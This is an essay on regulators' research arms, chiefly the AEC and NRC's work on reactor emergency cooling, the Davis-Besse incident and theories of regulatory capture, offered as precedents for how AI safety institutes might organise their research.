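# Research Arms of Regulators in Nuclear Power, Aviation, Medicine and Measurement as Precedents for AI Safety Institutes

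## What a regulator's research arm does and what regulatory capture means

A regulator's research arm is the part of the regulator, or a public body serving it, that runs or commissions scientific work for regulatory decisions. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays for experiments on how reactors behave in accidents, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a technical centre where engineers do fire tests on aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no enforcement powers, supplies measurement methods that agencies and firms use.

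AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour, and in some countries they also do safety research. Governments that have founded one have to decide how much science to pay for. The research may give officials the knowledge to contradict a firm, but it may also tie them more closely to the firms, because the researchers need the firms' products and data.

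### How a regulator decides, and what the firm knows

The NRC grants licences to build or run reactors, the FAA certifies an aircraft design after finding that it meets safety standards, and the FDA approves drugs for sale. Each decision starts with an application, so the firm assembles most of the evidence. A rule, by contrast, binds every firm of a given kind, and a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before making it final.

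The firm usually knows more than the regulator because it designed the product, ran the tests and saw the prototypes fail. Reiss (2014) writes that industry "usually has information no one else has" and shares it more readily with a regulator it regards as friendly. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models this situation formally. In the model, only the firm knows the effects of different policies, and the agency can learn about them only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome is to what the firm prefers. When the agency wants something different from the firm, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns against the firm.

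In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that AI regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers comply, "urgently build up regulatory capacity", and introduce more specific rules later. They recommend this partly because they think a regulator with limited knowledge can judge a company's safety practices better than it can write detailed practices for it to follow.

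### Four uses of research

A regulator can use research to set limits. For example, a laboratory can heat fuel cladding (the metal tube around a reactor's uranium pellets) in steam until it turns brittle, and the regulator can use the results to set a maximum cladding temperature.

A regulator's research arm can also independently test firms' safety claims and methods, which nuclear regulators call confirmatory research. For example, it might run its own computer model of a burst pipe and compare the peak temperature it predicts with the applicant's figure. The check is more useful the more independent it is, because a regulator that borrows the applicant's model and data will mostly reproduce the applicant's mistakes.

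Less visibly, in-house research also helps a regulator keep expert staff. A scientist who grows cells in an FDA lab will probably be better at reviewing applications for cell therapies, and has more reason to stay at the agency. An agency that contracts out all its experiments can still set limits and check claims, but it loses much of this benefit.

Finally, research can find hazards that nobody has reported. For example, an aviation authority can burn a pallet of lithium batteries in a mock cargo hold before such a fire destroys an airline's aircraft. Firms have less reason to look for hazards, since finding one may lead to a required repair.

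### Capture, from Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

Academics have long worried about regulators' closeness to industry, and much of their work draws on *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist Stigler. He argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry wants from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. US quotas on imported oil, which by his figures cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, show why an industry might prefer control to cash, since existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer.

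Stigler argues that the public puts up with this because voting on each such issue would be far more trouble than it is worth to them. ProMarket (2021), the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, credits the economist Mancur Olson with the other half of the argument, that a small group of producers can organise more easily than millions of consumers, and can then lobby, pay for campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office.

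Stigler's main evidence was the limits that every US state had placed on the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s. Railways lost the most business to trucks on short hauls, so he expected tight limits where rail hauls were short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. Across 48 states, those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too uncertain to be strong evidence. The rules in Texas and Louisiana favoured railways more openly. They allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, and 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

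Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, although readers came to identify it with the idea. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler and his followers inferred a regulation's purpose from who benefited. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for beneficiaries will find some.

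Carpenter and Moss define capture more narrowly, as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest by the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused much of the move. This standard is hard to meet, and they think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest. The now-defunct Board controlled entry to US airline routes, and Stigler noted in 1971 that it had let in no new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find industry intent hard to prove.

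The main concern for safety regulators is corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. By contrast, the firms Stigler described mostly wanted more regulation, to protect them from competitors.

*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion of Carpenter and Moss's book, also treats capture as a matter of degree. A regulation with benefits B and costs K is worth having if B − K ≥ η, where η is the least net benefit that would make regulating worthwhile. Capture, which causes a loss C, is strong if B − K − C < η, in which case the public would do better without the regulation or with a new regime in its place. It is weak if C < B − K − η, in which case the public loses something but is still better off with the regulation. A research arm adds to K, so to be worthwhile it has to raise B or lower C by at least as much.

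The requirement of intent is the most contestable part of the definition. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead them to miss some cases, but they think over-diagnosis is the more common error. Baxter, writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, defines capture as "heavily disproportionate influence" by one interest group to the improper disadvantage of others, and does not require intent. A regulator's laboratory could drift towards industry's view of a problem over twenty years without anyone in industry having planned it, and that would be capture under Baxter's definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's.

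### Money and jobs, information and outlook

The traditional theory attributes capture to material self-interest. An agency may depend on the regulated firms for its funds, legislators whom the firms support may pressure it, and its officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry.

Regulators can also be captured through information. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) summarises the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account of "information capture". US administrative law obliges agencies to take every submission into account, so interest groups can bury them in complex material and get favourable policies out of the confusion. Kwak also cites Nicholas Bagley's point that an agency acting in good faith may still depend on information from firms and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". This kind of capture can happen without bribes or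 officials seeking industry jobs. Research addresses it more directly than it does the other mechanisms in this literature.

Kwak focuses on shared outlook, which he calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. The experiments he cites studied people in general rather than regulators. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though the platoons were assigned at random. His evidence from regulation is more anecdotal. In 2010, staff preparing the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook someone in the room for a member of the Bureau's staff. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the existing bank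 regulator.

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. Bank supervisors are also an imperfect guide to reactor engineers or toxicologists, who have their own professional loyalties. But a research arm puts its staff in frequent contact with industry scientists, who are often the best-paid and best-equipped people in the field, and those are roughly the conditions Kwak describes.

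### Dependence without capture

An agency depends on industry when it relies on regulated firms for data, expertise, money, test objects or staff. This dependence can lead to capture, but an agency can depend heavily on firms and still decide against them.

McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, gives the clearest argument for distinguishing reliance on industry from capture. As Moss and Carpenter report it, a regulator in a complex field may seem to favour industry while honestly pursuing the public interest, because it needs specialised information from business. The result may even be the best available if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. Moss and Carpenter add that the problem does not arise in every complex field, and cite American drug regulation, where the information that regulation generates overcomes it.

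A regulator that cuts off contact with firms gets closer to what the public wants, but it also learns less. Tai (2019) points out in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that firms produce useful information because they expect to gain influence from it. Reiss would go further and stop calling close relationships "capture", because the word implies they are bad before anyone has looked at the benefits. That seems too generous as a general rule, since information capture and cultural capture also work through close relationships, but she is right that a close relationship alone doesn't prove capture.

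### Two predictions

Doing its own research may make a regulator less dependent on the industry it regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, compared three US public health agencies, including the FDA, with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which has been far less independent of gun dealers. The health agencies had built up their own "scientific expertise and technical competence", which he credits with strengthening their legitimacy and autonomy. McCarty similarly recommends that key officials train and build their careers outside the regulated industry. Cuéllar's comparison is suggestive, but it covers few agencies, and the causation could run the other way, since an agency that the public already trusts may find it easier to get money for laboratories.

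The opposing view is that research draws the regulator closer to industry. Experiments need irradiated fuel, aircraft parts or unreleased compounds, and often only the firms have them. Projects follow the products that firms plan to submit. Industry also pays for the same skills that make a scientist useful to the agency. In the same volume, Luigi Zingales asks whether academic economists are themselves subject to capture. If a whole profession leans towards industry, a regulator that hires from it will lean too, however honest its staff. His subject was economics, so someone would have to check whether the argument also applies to nuclear engineering or pharmacology.

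Both effects could operate in the same laboratory. Moving the research to a separate body does not obviously settle the matter either. Some theorists favour dividing responsibility among several regulators because that makes collusion with industry harder. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on McCarty, reply that where the problem is a lack of expertise, division may leave each agency with less capacity and a greater need for industry insiders.

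### Accidents that did not happen, and five questions

Accident records are mostly a poor way to compare regulators. Suppose good regulation halves the yearly chance of a severe accident at a reactor, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. A country with 100 reactors would then have about an 86% chance of going thirty years without such an accident under the better regulator and 74% under the worse one, so a clean record is weak evidence of good regulation. An accident is also weak evidence of bad regulation since, as Kwak says of the financial crisis, policies have probabilistic outcomes and a bad result does not prove a bad policy. A decade without accidents may also be due to the firm's own caution.

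Capture is no easier to measure. An essay in ProMarket complains that society has never settled on the measurements or warning signs that would identify it. What an observer can often establish is how an agency arranged its research, and whether a finding that was unwelcome to industry changed a decision. Five questions make the arrangements comparable:

- Who sets the research agenda? If projects follow the applications that firms intend to file, the answers arrive on time, but questions that no firm wants asked may go unasked.
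- Who pays? The money can come from taxpayers, from fees on the regulated firms, or from firms that share the cost of an experiment.
- Who owns the data and the test facilities? A regulator may own the furnace and still need the manufacturer's alloy to put in it.
- Do the results bind the decision? A finding may become a legal limit, or it may go to an official who is free to set it aside.
- Who reviews the work? Kwak thinks that academic advisory boards might help agencies to consider a wider range of research. Zingales's worry applies to those boards as well, particularly in a small field where most qualified reviewers have at some point worked for the industry.

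## The reactor cooling dispute that separated US nuclear regulation from promotion

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1974, preceded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power, regulated it and sponsored research into its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, criticism of the AEC's regulation was so strong by 1974 that both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. One of the most damaging disputes was about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core.

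### One agency, three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the AEC to encourage the new industry and protect the public from its hazards, in addition to running the weapons programme. Walker and Wellock, both historians at the NRC, judge in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that these functions were in many ways inseparable but incompatible within a single agency. AEC officials worried about regulating too heavily. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, feared that nuclear power would "be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

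The AEC licensed a plant in two steps. It granted a construction permit if it found the utility's safety analysis acceptable, and an operating licence once the finished plant met its requirements. A utility could start building while safety questions were still open, and the AEC counted on finding the answers in time. In 1956 the AEC gave a group of utilities a permit for an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, despite the reservations of its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency, was furious.

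The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed the applications but did not control the safety experiments. The Division of Reactor Development and Technology, led by the forceful Milton Shaw, controlled them, and its main business was developing new reactors. According to Walker (1992), the regulatory staff asked for a study of designs that could survive a fuel meltdown even if emergency cooling failed, and Shaw's division ignored the request. The staff did not always find out what a research project would cost or when it would finish. Peter Morris, who ran reactor licensing, protested that he urgently needed this information so that the money would go to the most useful work. The NRC sponsored Walker's history, *Containing the Atom*, but he says its conclusions were his own.

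George Kavanagh, the official to whom Shaw reported, told the Joint Committee in 1967 that such friction was natural. He said researchers are disappointed when regulators still have questions after an expensive experiment, while regulators find that the answers come late and settle less than they hoped. That is probably true of most regulators' research arms, but at the AEC the research division also controlled the funding.

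### The research budget

Nearly all the plants US utilities were ordering were light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Between 1968 and 1971 the AEC spent about $23 million a year on research into their safety, down from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s. The White House's Bureau of the Budget was holding spending down, while both the Commission and the Joint Committee wanted rapid progress on the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. Shaw cut light-water research and raised spending on breeder safety, which reached $7 million in fiscal 1970. Some light-water tests stopped, and the contractor in Idaho laid off researchers. Walker could not establish how hard the regulatory staff fought the cuts, but he thinks protest would have been futile because the Commission supported Shaw.

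Even after the cuts, the AEC was spending more on light-water safety research than on regulation. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' 1974 report, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, put the regulatory budget at $9 million in fiscal 1969 and $16 million in fiscal 1971. So the regulatory staff depended on evidence from a programme that had a larger budget than theirs and was run by an official with other priorities.

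The Bureau of the Budget also asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing so many reactors it had judged safe. The AEC replied that construction permits were not operating licences, and that many safety issues still had to be resolved before a substantial number of the plants could run.

Promotion was not the only cause of delay. The centrepiece of the programme was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a reactor in Idaho in which engineers would deliberately let the coolant escape. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, managed it badly. In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of LOFT from studying an uncontrolled accident to studying emergency cooling, and the redesign nearly stopped construction for two years. Shaw then insisted on strict quality standards, which Phillips thought pointless for a reactor built to undergo an accident. By early 1970 Shaw's division expected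 the main experiments to begin in late 1974, years after the AEC would have to decide on many large plants. Walker suspects that tight budgets were not the main reason for the delay.

The manufacturers did not want more of this research. They thought their designs already had ample safety margins, complained that the AEC studied wildly unlikely accidents, and refused to pay a larger share. If the AEC had simply been serving the industry, it would have had little reason to keep paying for LOFT. Its bias is easier to trace to the promotional mission Congress had given it. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent by the industry, so it does not fit this case well.

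### How emergency cooling should work

In the commonest type of light-water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. The core contains tens of thousands of thin fuel rods, each a zirconium-alloy tube (the cladding) filled with uranium pellets. The accident that regulators worried about most goes like this:

1. A large coolant pipe breaks. The pressure collapses, and most of the water flashes into steam and rushes out of the break in well under a minute.
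2. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel goes on producing heat, at first about 7% of full power. In a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, that is roughly 200 megawatts, with very little water left to carry it away.
3. The cladding heats up and reacts with the steam. The reaction oxidises the metal, gives off hydrogen and yet more heat, and goes faster as the temperature rises. Oxidised cladding is brittle.
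4. Pressurised tanks, and then pumps, inject cold water. It has to run down the gap between the core and the wall of the reactor vessel, fill the bottom of the vessel, and rise through the core.
5. If the water arrives too late, the brittle cladding may shatter as it cools, and the debris can block the channels between the rods.

The fourth step is the delicate one because steam from the hot core flows out along the same route the water must take in.

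Emergency cooling became more important as manufacturers sold larger reactors in the 1960s. A melted core in a large plant might break through the containment building, so the AEC could no longer rely on the building as the last defence. When the Advisory Committee reviewed Indian Point 2, a plant north of New York City, it wrote a letter, now in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asking for emergency cooling with more flow capacity and for a review of the forces that escaping coolant would exert inside the vessel. The committee was willing to let the designers resolve these issues during construction.

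### The tests in Idaho

While LOFT was still unfinished, AEC contractors in Idaho were running much smaller experiments, the semiscale tests. They heated a nine-inch simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water out through a simulated pipe break, and injected emergency water. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, steam pressure in the vessel held the emergency water back, and about 90% of it went around the core and out through the break without cooling it. This surprised the investigators, whose computer programs had predicted that the water would reach the core.

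Defenders of the existing plants correctly answered that the apparatus was not a reactor. Real fuel rods are about twelve feet long, longer than those in the test rig. The rig also had only one cooling loop, while a commercial plant has several, so steam trapped in the rig might have escaped through the unbroken loops of a real plant. Nobody could show from these tests that emergency cooling would fail in a full-size reactor.

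But nobody could show that the emergency cooling would work, either. No larger test existed, and the case for the plants rested on computer programs of the same kind as those that had just mispredicted the test on a nine-inch core. If the rig was too crude to count as evidence against the plants, the AEC had very little experimental evidence in their favour. For a regulator, the failed prediction was arguably more worrying than the lost water. The rig's odd geometry might explain the water loss, but the programs were supposed to allow for geometry.

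The Commission acted fairly quickly. According to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), it published four interim criteria on 29 June 1971, effective at once, and cited its own semiscale tests among the reasons. The best-known criterion required applicants to show by calculation that the peak temperature of the cladding would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C).

This did not satisfy the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed at MIT in 1969 around scientists' objections to the misuse of technology, especially in Vietnam and the arms race. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, the group entered the reactor dispute partly by chance, after a reporter put Daniel Ford, who was looking for technical help, in touch with its chairman, the physicist James MacKenzie. The group argued that the tests had removed the basis for confidence in emergency cooling. Opponents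 of individual plants made the same argument at licensing hearings, and in November 1971 the Commission opened a single national rulemaking on the criteria.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The hearings ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, with about six months of sessions. Ford and Kendall (1974), who sided with the critics, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm. The AEC set up the board that heard the evidence and staffed it with its own employees, so the board was hardly neutral.

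The most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own experts. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, specialists on the regulatory staff, had advised in an internal memorandum before the interim criteria came out that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough to license plants on that basis. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied cladding at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, testified to his own reservations and named other researchers who shared them. William Cottrell, who directed Oak Ridge's nuclear safety work, had told the AEC that his group was not sure the criteria were adequate. The AEC's critics made much of this public through internal documents and cross-examination.

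In December 1973 the Commission announced its final criteria, which lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and capped oxidation at 17% of the cladding's thickness. Both limits drew partly on Oak Ridge experiments in which researchers crushed rings of oxidised cladding to see when they became brittle. Applicants also had to assume that water injected while steam was still rushing out of the break never reached the core, as had happened in Idaho. The NRC kept the 2,200°F limit when it revised the rule in 1988 after further research.

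The AEC's research did change its rules, in the direction manufacturers liked least. But the research did little for the AEC's reputation, and more experiments under Shaw would not have helped, because the same agency had underfunded the light-water programme to pay for the breeder and had adopted its interim criteria despite its own specialists' doubts.

### What Congress did about it

The oil crisis also contributed to the split. President Nixon wanted one agency to develop every source of energy, and his administration proposed building it from the AEC's laboratories, so the regulators had to be placed elsewhere. The original bill would have made them a separate commission without a research office. For research, they would have relied on outside contractors or on the new development agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which was to help set research priorities.

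The Senate committee thought this was too close to the existing arrangement. It called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In fiscal 1974 the division received 14% of the combined money for civilian reactor development and regulation, and it had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff. The committee argued that completing the separation required giving the new regulator its own research managers, with guaranteed access to ERDA's laboratories, and not limiting it to evaluating other people's work.

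The committee's phrase "in-house research capability" referred to a staff that would manage research, without laboratories of its own. The committee expected most of the 54 people in the AEC's Office of Reactor Safety Research, who were managers, to move to the new regulator. Contractors did all the experiments, mostly in AEC-owned facilities, and would continue to do so. The new regulator would control the research money, an expected $53 million out of a first-year operating budget of $125.4 million.

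The committee's report does not fully state the case against a nuclear research office, but it prints an argument about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that raises the same issue. The administration wanted to move most of the EPA's research on energy-related pollution to ERDA. Senator Henry Jackson accepted that the EPA needed research to check its own regulations, but he worried that ERDA might lack the authority to run a comprehensive programme if work on engines and power-plant emissions stayed at the EPA. Senator Edmund Muskie replied that research that supports regulation belongs with the regulator and development belongs with the developer, and he cited the proposed nuclear office as a precedent. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, since the same cooling experiment can help a manufacturer improve a design and a regulator check it. Having two sets of research managers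 also costs more, although the committee estimated the net cost of the whole reorganisation at only about $4 million a year.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*), and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. Section 205 of the Act established an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The Commission appoints and can remove the office's director, who may report directly to the Commission. The office recommends research and is responsible for "engaging in or contracting for research which the Commission deems necessary" for licensing and related regulation. Other federal agencies must cooperate in setting priorities, supply research services "on a reimbursable basis" and give the NRC physical access to their facilities. Section 201 describes the purpose of the transferred research staff as "confirmatory assessment", which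 ties the office to checking safety rather than developing reactors.

Under section 203, the head of reactor licensing recommends the research the Commission needs. Morris, who held the equivalent job at the AEC, had to plead with another division for its schedules. His successors could take their requests to an office that answered to the same commissioners.

The separation did not end the complaints. The Union of Concerned Scientists claimed in a book on the NRC's first decade, excerpted in The Scientist as *The NRC Puts Safety Second*, that the agency's "primary and instinctive allegiance is still to the industry it regulates". The group had been fighting the AEC and its successor for years, so its verdict is hardly neutral. But the Act had left the experiments in the developers' laboratories. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, and the NRC kept buying research from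 a department whose mission included developing nuclear power.

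## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office, 1975 to 2026

The engineers and scientists in the NRC's research office plan experiments, pay others to run them, and turn the results into computer programs, reports and guidance for the rest of the agency. The Department of Energy's national laboratories do much of the experimental work, and universities and private contractors do most of the rest.

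### From a licensing question to an experiment

Most projects start with a "user need request", a memo in which the licensing office or another part of the NRC states a technical question, the decision that depends on it and the deadline for an answer. The research office replies with a plan and finds a contractor. For example, if a manufacturer plans to sell fuel with a new cladding alloy, the licensing office may ask how fast the alloy oxidises in steam. The research office can pay Argonne National Laboratory to heat samples in a furnace and measure the rate, which the licensing staff can compare with the manufacturer's figure.

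Because most projects start this way, the agenda mostly follows what companies intend to file. The office keeps a small part of its budget for questions that nobody else in the agency has asked, mainly about technologies that are years away from an application.

The office also maintains computer programs, which nuclear engineers call codes. TRACE predicts the flow and temperature of water and steam during an accident, FAST predicts how fuel rods behave, and MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the NRC, models an accident through melting and the release of radioactive material. When a utility submits its analysis of a pipe break, NRC staff can model the same plant in TRACE and compare peak cladding temperatures. If the utility calculates 1,900°F and TRACE gives 1,850°F, the reviewer has some reason to trust the utility's method. If TRACE gives 2,150°F instead, the reviewer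 will ask what explains the gap, which may be one assumption about how fast steam leaves the break.

These checks are only partly independent. The utility supplies the plant's dimensions and operating data, and both codes were tested against many of the same experiments. A phenomenon that no experiment has captured could be missing from both. The staff also don't repeat every calculation, and tend to concentrate on cases where the margin is small or the method is new.

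Idaho National Laboratory builds and updates risk models of the operating plants for the NRC, covering accidents with many possible causes. Each model lists the events that could start an accident, how often each is expected to happen, and the probability that the safety systems then fail. Multiplying frequency by probability for each event and adding the results gives the yearly frequency of core damage. For example, if a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence adds one in a million per year. Plant owners have more detailed models, but the NRC uses its own, mainly to judge how serious an equipment failure or inspection finding was, so it does not have to accept the owner's estimate.

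The research budget grew quickly from the $53 million the Senate committee had expected for the first year. It reached around $200 million a year in the early 1980s, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 1986 a National Research Council committee thought the programme had deteriorated badly enough to call its report *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research*. By the late 1990s the budget had fallen to well under half its peak, before adjusting for inflation. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors and the large test facilities had closed. In recent years the office has had roughly 200 staff.

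### The Loss-of-Fluid Test and the 1988 rule

Operators ran the first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core at LOFT, the test reactor in Idaho, in December 1978, about four years later than the AEC had planned. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth of the output of a large commercial plant, and its fuel rods were about five and a half feet long. To imitate the sudden break of a main coolant pipe, operators opened fast-acting valves and let the water escape while hundreds of instruments recorded what happened in the core.

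The cladding peaked at about 960°F in the first of these tests and at about 1,190°F in the second, run at higher power in May 1979. The legal limit was 2,200°F. Emergency water reached the core, and the pumps in the unbroken loop also helped by pushing a surge of water through it in the first seconds after the break, which briefly rewetted the rods, an effect that licensing calculations ignored.

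A third test, in 1982, gave reason for caution. The operators let the pumps run down quickly, the early surge did not cool the rods as it had before, and the cladding reached about 1,480°F. That temperature was still far below the limit, but the test showed how much the results depended on the pumps. The rods were also less than half the length of commercial ones, and some specialists suspected that the thermocouples fixed to the outside of the rods drew off heat like cooling fins, making the results look better than they should have.

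Other experiments each addressed one weak point. Oak Ridge researchers measured the reaction between cladding and steam and found it slower than the formula in the AEC's rule predicted. Better measurements reduced the uncertainty in decay heat to a few per cent, while the rule required applicants to add 20%. The semiscale tests had raised the question of how much emergency water would be lost. Answering it required a full-size vessel, which West Germany built at Mannheim as part of a joint programme with Japan and the United States. Steam rose on the side of the vessel nearest the break while water ran down the other side. Small rigs had no room for this separation, so they had exaggerated the water loss.

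The AEC's 1973 criteria had required applicants to make a pessimistic assumption at each of these steps. The assumptions compounded, so the calculated temperature could be hundreds of degrees above any realistic estimate. In September 1988 the NRC amended the rule to let applicants use realistic calculations if they estimated the uncertainty and showed with high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The temperature and oxidation limits stayed the same. In guidance the following year, the NRC took "high probability" to mean 95%.

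Applicants often meet the requirement by running the code many times with randomly drawn inputs. They give each uncertain input, such as decay heat or the size of the break, a range based on data, and draw a new value from each range for every run. The chance that at least one of n runs exceeds the true 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 95% for n = 59. So if the hottest of 59 runs is below 2,200°F, the applicant can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the possible outcomes are too. This holds only if the input ranges are realistic and the code is right, which is why the experiments matter.

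The research therefore supported the earlier claim that emergency cooling would work. It also saved the industry money, because utilities could run fuel harder, arrange it more economically, and raise output at some plants.

The case for calling this competence is fairly strong. The experiments came first, the Japanese and German governments paid for some of them, and the results were public. The manufacturers had not wanted LOFT, so they are unlikely to have arranged it. Without its own evidence, the regulator would have had to keep a rule it suspected was too strict or take the industry's word that it was. The public also gains when a plant produces more electricity at the same level of safety.

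The NRC's response to research that supported tighter requirements is less reassuring. In the 2000s Argonne tested cladding that had spent years in commercial reactors and found that hydrogen absorbed in normal operation can make it brittle well before it reaches the 17% oxidation limit. NRC staff drafted a stricter rule and sent a final version to the Commission in 2016, but the Commission went years without making a decision. It had a respectable reason not to hurry, because the staff had checked that operating plants had enough margin in practice. Still, the NRC adopted a rule when research supported relaxing a requirement and stalled when research supported tightening it. Anyone looking for regulatory capture should probably pay more attention to that difference than to the 1988 rule alone.

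### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the utility FirstEnergy operated Davis-Besse, a reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio. The reactor's control rods enter through nickel-alloy nozzles in the vessel head, its thick steel lid. French engineers had found cracks in nozzles of this kind in 1991, and the NRC had followed the problem since. In early 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the nozzles instead of along them. If a crack goes all the way around, the pressure inside can force the nozzle out and leave a hole in the vessel.

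In August 2001 the NRC asked plant owners what they had done about this, and wanted the nozzles at the most susceptible plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, but their managers did not issue it, and the two sides agreed that the plant would shut down on 16 February 2002.

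In March, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity the size of a football beside it. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held in the water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had raised the chance of core damage over the year before the shutdown by about 6 in 1,000. The agency's usual benchmark for a plant is 1 in 10,000 per year.

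The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency had decided to wait largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting, although its own standard was reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the conclusion about cost and defended the decision as a judgement about risk. In 2004 Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found serious flaws in the risk estimate behind the decision.

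The agency's expertise did not settle the matter, partly because it was incomplete. The NRC had warned plants about boric acid in 1988, but many engineers assumed that coolant leaking onto a hot head would boil off and leave dry crystals, which do little harm. More research might have corrected that assumption.

Laboratory work can show how nozzles crack, but it took an inspection to find out what was on top of this particular reactor. The NRC relied on FirstEnergy for that information, and the company gave it misleading accounts of past inspections. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. The company later paid $28 million to settle a federal criminal investigation and accepted that employees had made false statements.

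The research office also had no power to close a plant. Its findings went to managers who had to weigh a probable but unproven defect against a certain and expensive shutdown. The managers effectively put the burden of proof on their own staff. The case resembles corrosive capture because the company pushed for weaker enforcement and enforcement weakened. But it was one decision, and Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

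### Fees, shared experiments and borrowed laboratories

Taxpayers paid for most of LOFT. Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the firms it regulates, with exceptions that have changed over time. Applicants pay by the hour for reviews, and each operating reactor also pays an annual fee of around $5 million, which covers most of the research. The firms cannot withhold the money or choose the projects, because Congress sets the budget. They can still complain about the bill, and research is easy to complain about because its benefits to any one plant are remote.

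The office also shares research with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund. Under a standing agreement, the two exchange data and split the cost of some experiments, and each is supposed to reach its own regulatory or commercial conclusions. EPRI and the manufacturer Westinghouse joined the NRC in sponsoring tests of how a core cools as water refills it, and the results contributed to the 1988 rule. In 2005, the NRC and EPRI jointly published the main method for estimating fire risk at US plants. Without such arrangements, the NRC would have trouble getting used fuel from commercial reactors, or would duplicate tests that the industry runs.

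The drawback is that EPRI also submits its own reports for NRC approval. In April 2026, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards completed a letter to the NRC chairman about an EPRI report on loss-of-coolant accidents, according to the committee's minutes (ACRS, 2026). A research manager who needs EPRI's fuel rods next year has at least some reason to avoid a dispute over its report this year. Sharing data is less of a problem than sharing interpretations, and the NRC can protect itself by doing its own analysis of the joint tests.

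The office's reliance on the Department of Energy is harder to avoid. Only a few laboratories in the country can handle highly radioactive fuel, and most belong to the department. These laboratories also help companies develop reactors. Federal law requires the NRC to check its contractors for conflicts of interest, but the agency still has few other laboratories to choose from.

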